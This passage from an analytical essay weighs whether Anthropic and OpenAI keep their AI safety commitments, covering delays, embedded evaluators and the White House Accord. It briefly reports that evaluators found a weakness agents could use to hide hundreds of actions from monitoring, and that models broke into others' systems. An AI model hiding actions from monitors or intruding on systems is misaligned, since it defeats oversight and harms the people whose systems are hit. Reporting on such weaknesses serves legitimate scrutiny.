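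Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because no known fault in a model forced it and Anthropic had not promised it. But it may have been too short to tell a good developer from a bad one. Even at the slowest growth rate considered in the previous section, the hypothetical developer would accept about four months of delay a year before it preferred to break its promise early. Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks, and OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than four weeks. Even a bad developer could have accepted any of these delays for the sake of a larger gain later.

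This depends on how likely a rival is to overtake the developer. If it had about a 60 per cent chance each year of losing its opportunity, and its gain grew only as fast as capital spending, it would not accept any costly delay. The same six-week delay would then be good evidence that Anthropic was not simply waiting. Anthropic knows far better than outsiders how close its rivals are, so it can also better judge what its delay shows.

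In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short run, but that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. To judge Amodei's claim, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic gave up with each choice and what it expected to gain later.

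Amodei also rejects a full halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out. Until Anthropic reaches that conclusion, it can keep the promise without giving anything up.

### Promises made since September

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside safety researchers working inside a company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI followed. The more these evaluators see, the more trade secrets a company exposes and the more embarrassing things they may find. Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators. thezvi doubts that either company is giving them all the access it promised, because real access is burdensome and annoying for a company with intellectual property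 to protect. If that is right, the companies have let evaluators in, which was the easier part of the promise, but within a few months have fallen short on the access they agreed to give.

Evaluators' published findings so far suggest that their access is useful. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research took part in a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

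The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader and, so far, less demanding. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to monitor its models in training and in use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord has no legal force, no penalties and no designated agency to supervise it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move towards lighter regulation, since in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine advanced models before release.

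The Accord partly fixes the main weakness of the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. But each company will hire its own auditor, and the Accord doesn't specify what the auditors should test.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines. By the end of December, the companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford all this, so we will learn almost nothing about its intentions if it meets these deadlines. Complying with the Accord will begin to require a sacrifice when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company is about to release.

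### Four readings of the record

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what kind of partner a company is. The table sets out four explanations. More than one may be true of the same company, since its leaders can differ.

| Reading | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the peak | The developer keeps cheap promises and accepts short delays while growth lasts. It leaves its promises standing until breaking them pays. | high scores on the 2023 commitments, brief pauses | Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pledge |
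| Sincere commitment | It accepts losses that nobody forces on it. It gives up a promise only if it thinks keeping it would do harm. | ASL-3 as a precaution, the November delay | the narrowing of ASL-3, incomplete access for evaluators |
| Changed aims or circumstances | It meant its promises, but weakens them when rivals, politics or money change what it wants or can do. | Anthropic's new policy | the November delay, 11 days after its shares began trading |
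| Outside pressure | It holds back after incidents and under scrutiny, and relaxes when attention fades. | the August pauses, the restrictions on Astra | ASL-3 in 2025, perhaps the November delay |

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is hard to explain on the waiting account. A developer that plans to break a promise later wants people to keep believing it, because their belief makes the betrayal profitable. By withdrawing the pledge in February, Anthropic gave up some of that trust and got nothing in return. A cynic could answer that it lost little, because few customers read such policies, and that it can now do things that would have been a scandal under the old policy. On that view, withdrawing the pledge gave Anthropic the same benefit as breaking it, with less damage to its reputation. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how much the pledge had improved Anthropic's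 reputation, and with whom.

Someone who believes that Anthropic is sincere can accept its explanation that pausing alone might make the world less safe. But a company that drops a promise because it can't keep it alone should work hard for rules that bind everyone, including itself, and outsiders can check whether it does. Amodei's November essay calls for such rules, including mandatory testing and a legal limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. However, these laws would burden rivals too, so supporting them is less of a sacrifice than pausing alone, and a company can support a law in public while weakening it in private. How Anthropic lobbies on the details of an actual bill would be better evidence than the essay. The narrowing of ASL-3 is harder to reconcile with sincerity than the new policy, because it had nothing to do with rivals and came just when the promise fell due, though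 it was a small change with a plausible reason.

Changed circumstances explain the new policy fairly well. Anthropic says that in 2023 it hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models became really dangerous, and they weren't. But the fear of less careful rivals was not new, because the 2025 footnote had already provided for them. If changed circumstances explain the policy, we would also expect Anthropic to become less cautious once it has public shareholders. It chose caution in its first big decision after the share sale, but one decision in the first two weeks is weak evidence.

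Outside pressure explains most of what happened in the summer, when both companies held back only after their models had broken into other people's systems. It doesn't explain ASL-3, which Anthropic adopted more than a year earlier. It's harder to tell whether pressure explains the November delay. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, but it came after months of alarm about AI, the employees' letter and his own public call to slow down. These could have put pressure on the company without any particular incident, and it would have looked foolish to carry on as before after his call.

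The November delay can therefore change an observer's view of the developer only a little. Suppose she thinks there was an 80 per cent chance that a sincere developer would have announced the delay, and a 60 per cent chance that one waiting for the peak would have. If she previously thought the two kinds of developer equally likely, she should now put the chance of sincerity at 57 per cent. She would learn more from a much longer delay, or from one that a close rival used to get ahead.

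What the companies do next should help show whether pressure or sincerity produced the pauses. If it was pressure, pauses should become shorter and rarer as people forget the July break-ins, unless there are more break-ins. OpenAI's return to training after 11 days doesn't settle this, since it had repaired the faults it found. Anthropic's pause on general releases is a better test because it has no announced end. Lifting it once the new safeguards are in place would fit sincerity. If Anthropic instead lifts it when a competitor releases a better model, with the safeguards unfinished, then the pause lasted only until it put the company at a disadvantage.
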